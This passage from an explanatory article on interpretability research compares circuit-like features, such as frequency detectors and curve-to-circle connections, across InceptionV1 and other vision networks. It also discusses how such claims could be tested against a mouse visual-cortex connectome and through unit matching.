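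Finding two factors isn't informative, because the researchers had asked for two, but nothing in the method required one to be fine and the other smooth, or the two to lie on opposite sides. Similar factors also appeared in networks without narrow layers like InceptionV1's, which addresses the doubt that those layers might have forced the weights into a simple pattern. Still, the comparison covers only one step of computation for one family of early detectors, and the researchers identified the factors in the other networks from feature visualisations.

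Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for claims about circuits. Researchers would need to find matching features across several layers of several networks, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network. The dog-head circuit would be a good candidate for this test. The larger comparisons don't meet this standard, since Li, Brown, Dravid, Mahner and their colleagues matched activations or similarities and did not compare the weights between matched features.

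The mouse study did examine some wiring, using a detailed map of connections in the visual cortex. Among 706 connected pairs of cells, the receiving cell tended to respond to more varied images than the sending cell. This fits the idea that the cortex builds flexible detectors from simpler ones, but it doesn't show whether the cells receive separate inputs for fine and coarse detail, as the detectors in InceptionV1 do.

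Unit matching could make the missing test easier. After pairing the curve detectors and circle detectors of two convolutional networks, a researcher could compare the grids of weights that connect curve detectors to circle detectors in each network. But if only 100 of the 256 units feeding a circle detector had counterparts, the researcher could compare only those 100 grids. The other 156 inputs might function differently in each network, even if the two circle detectors fired on exactly the same photographs.
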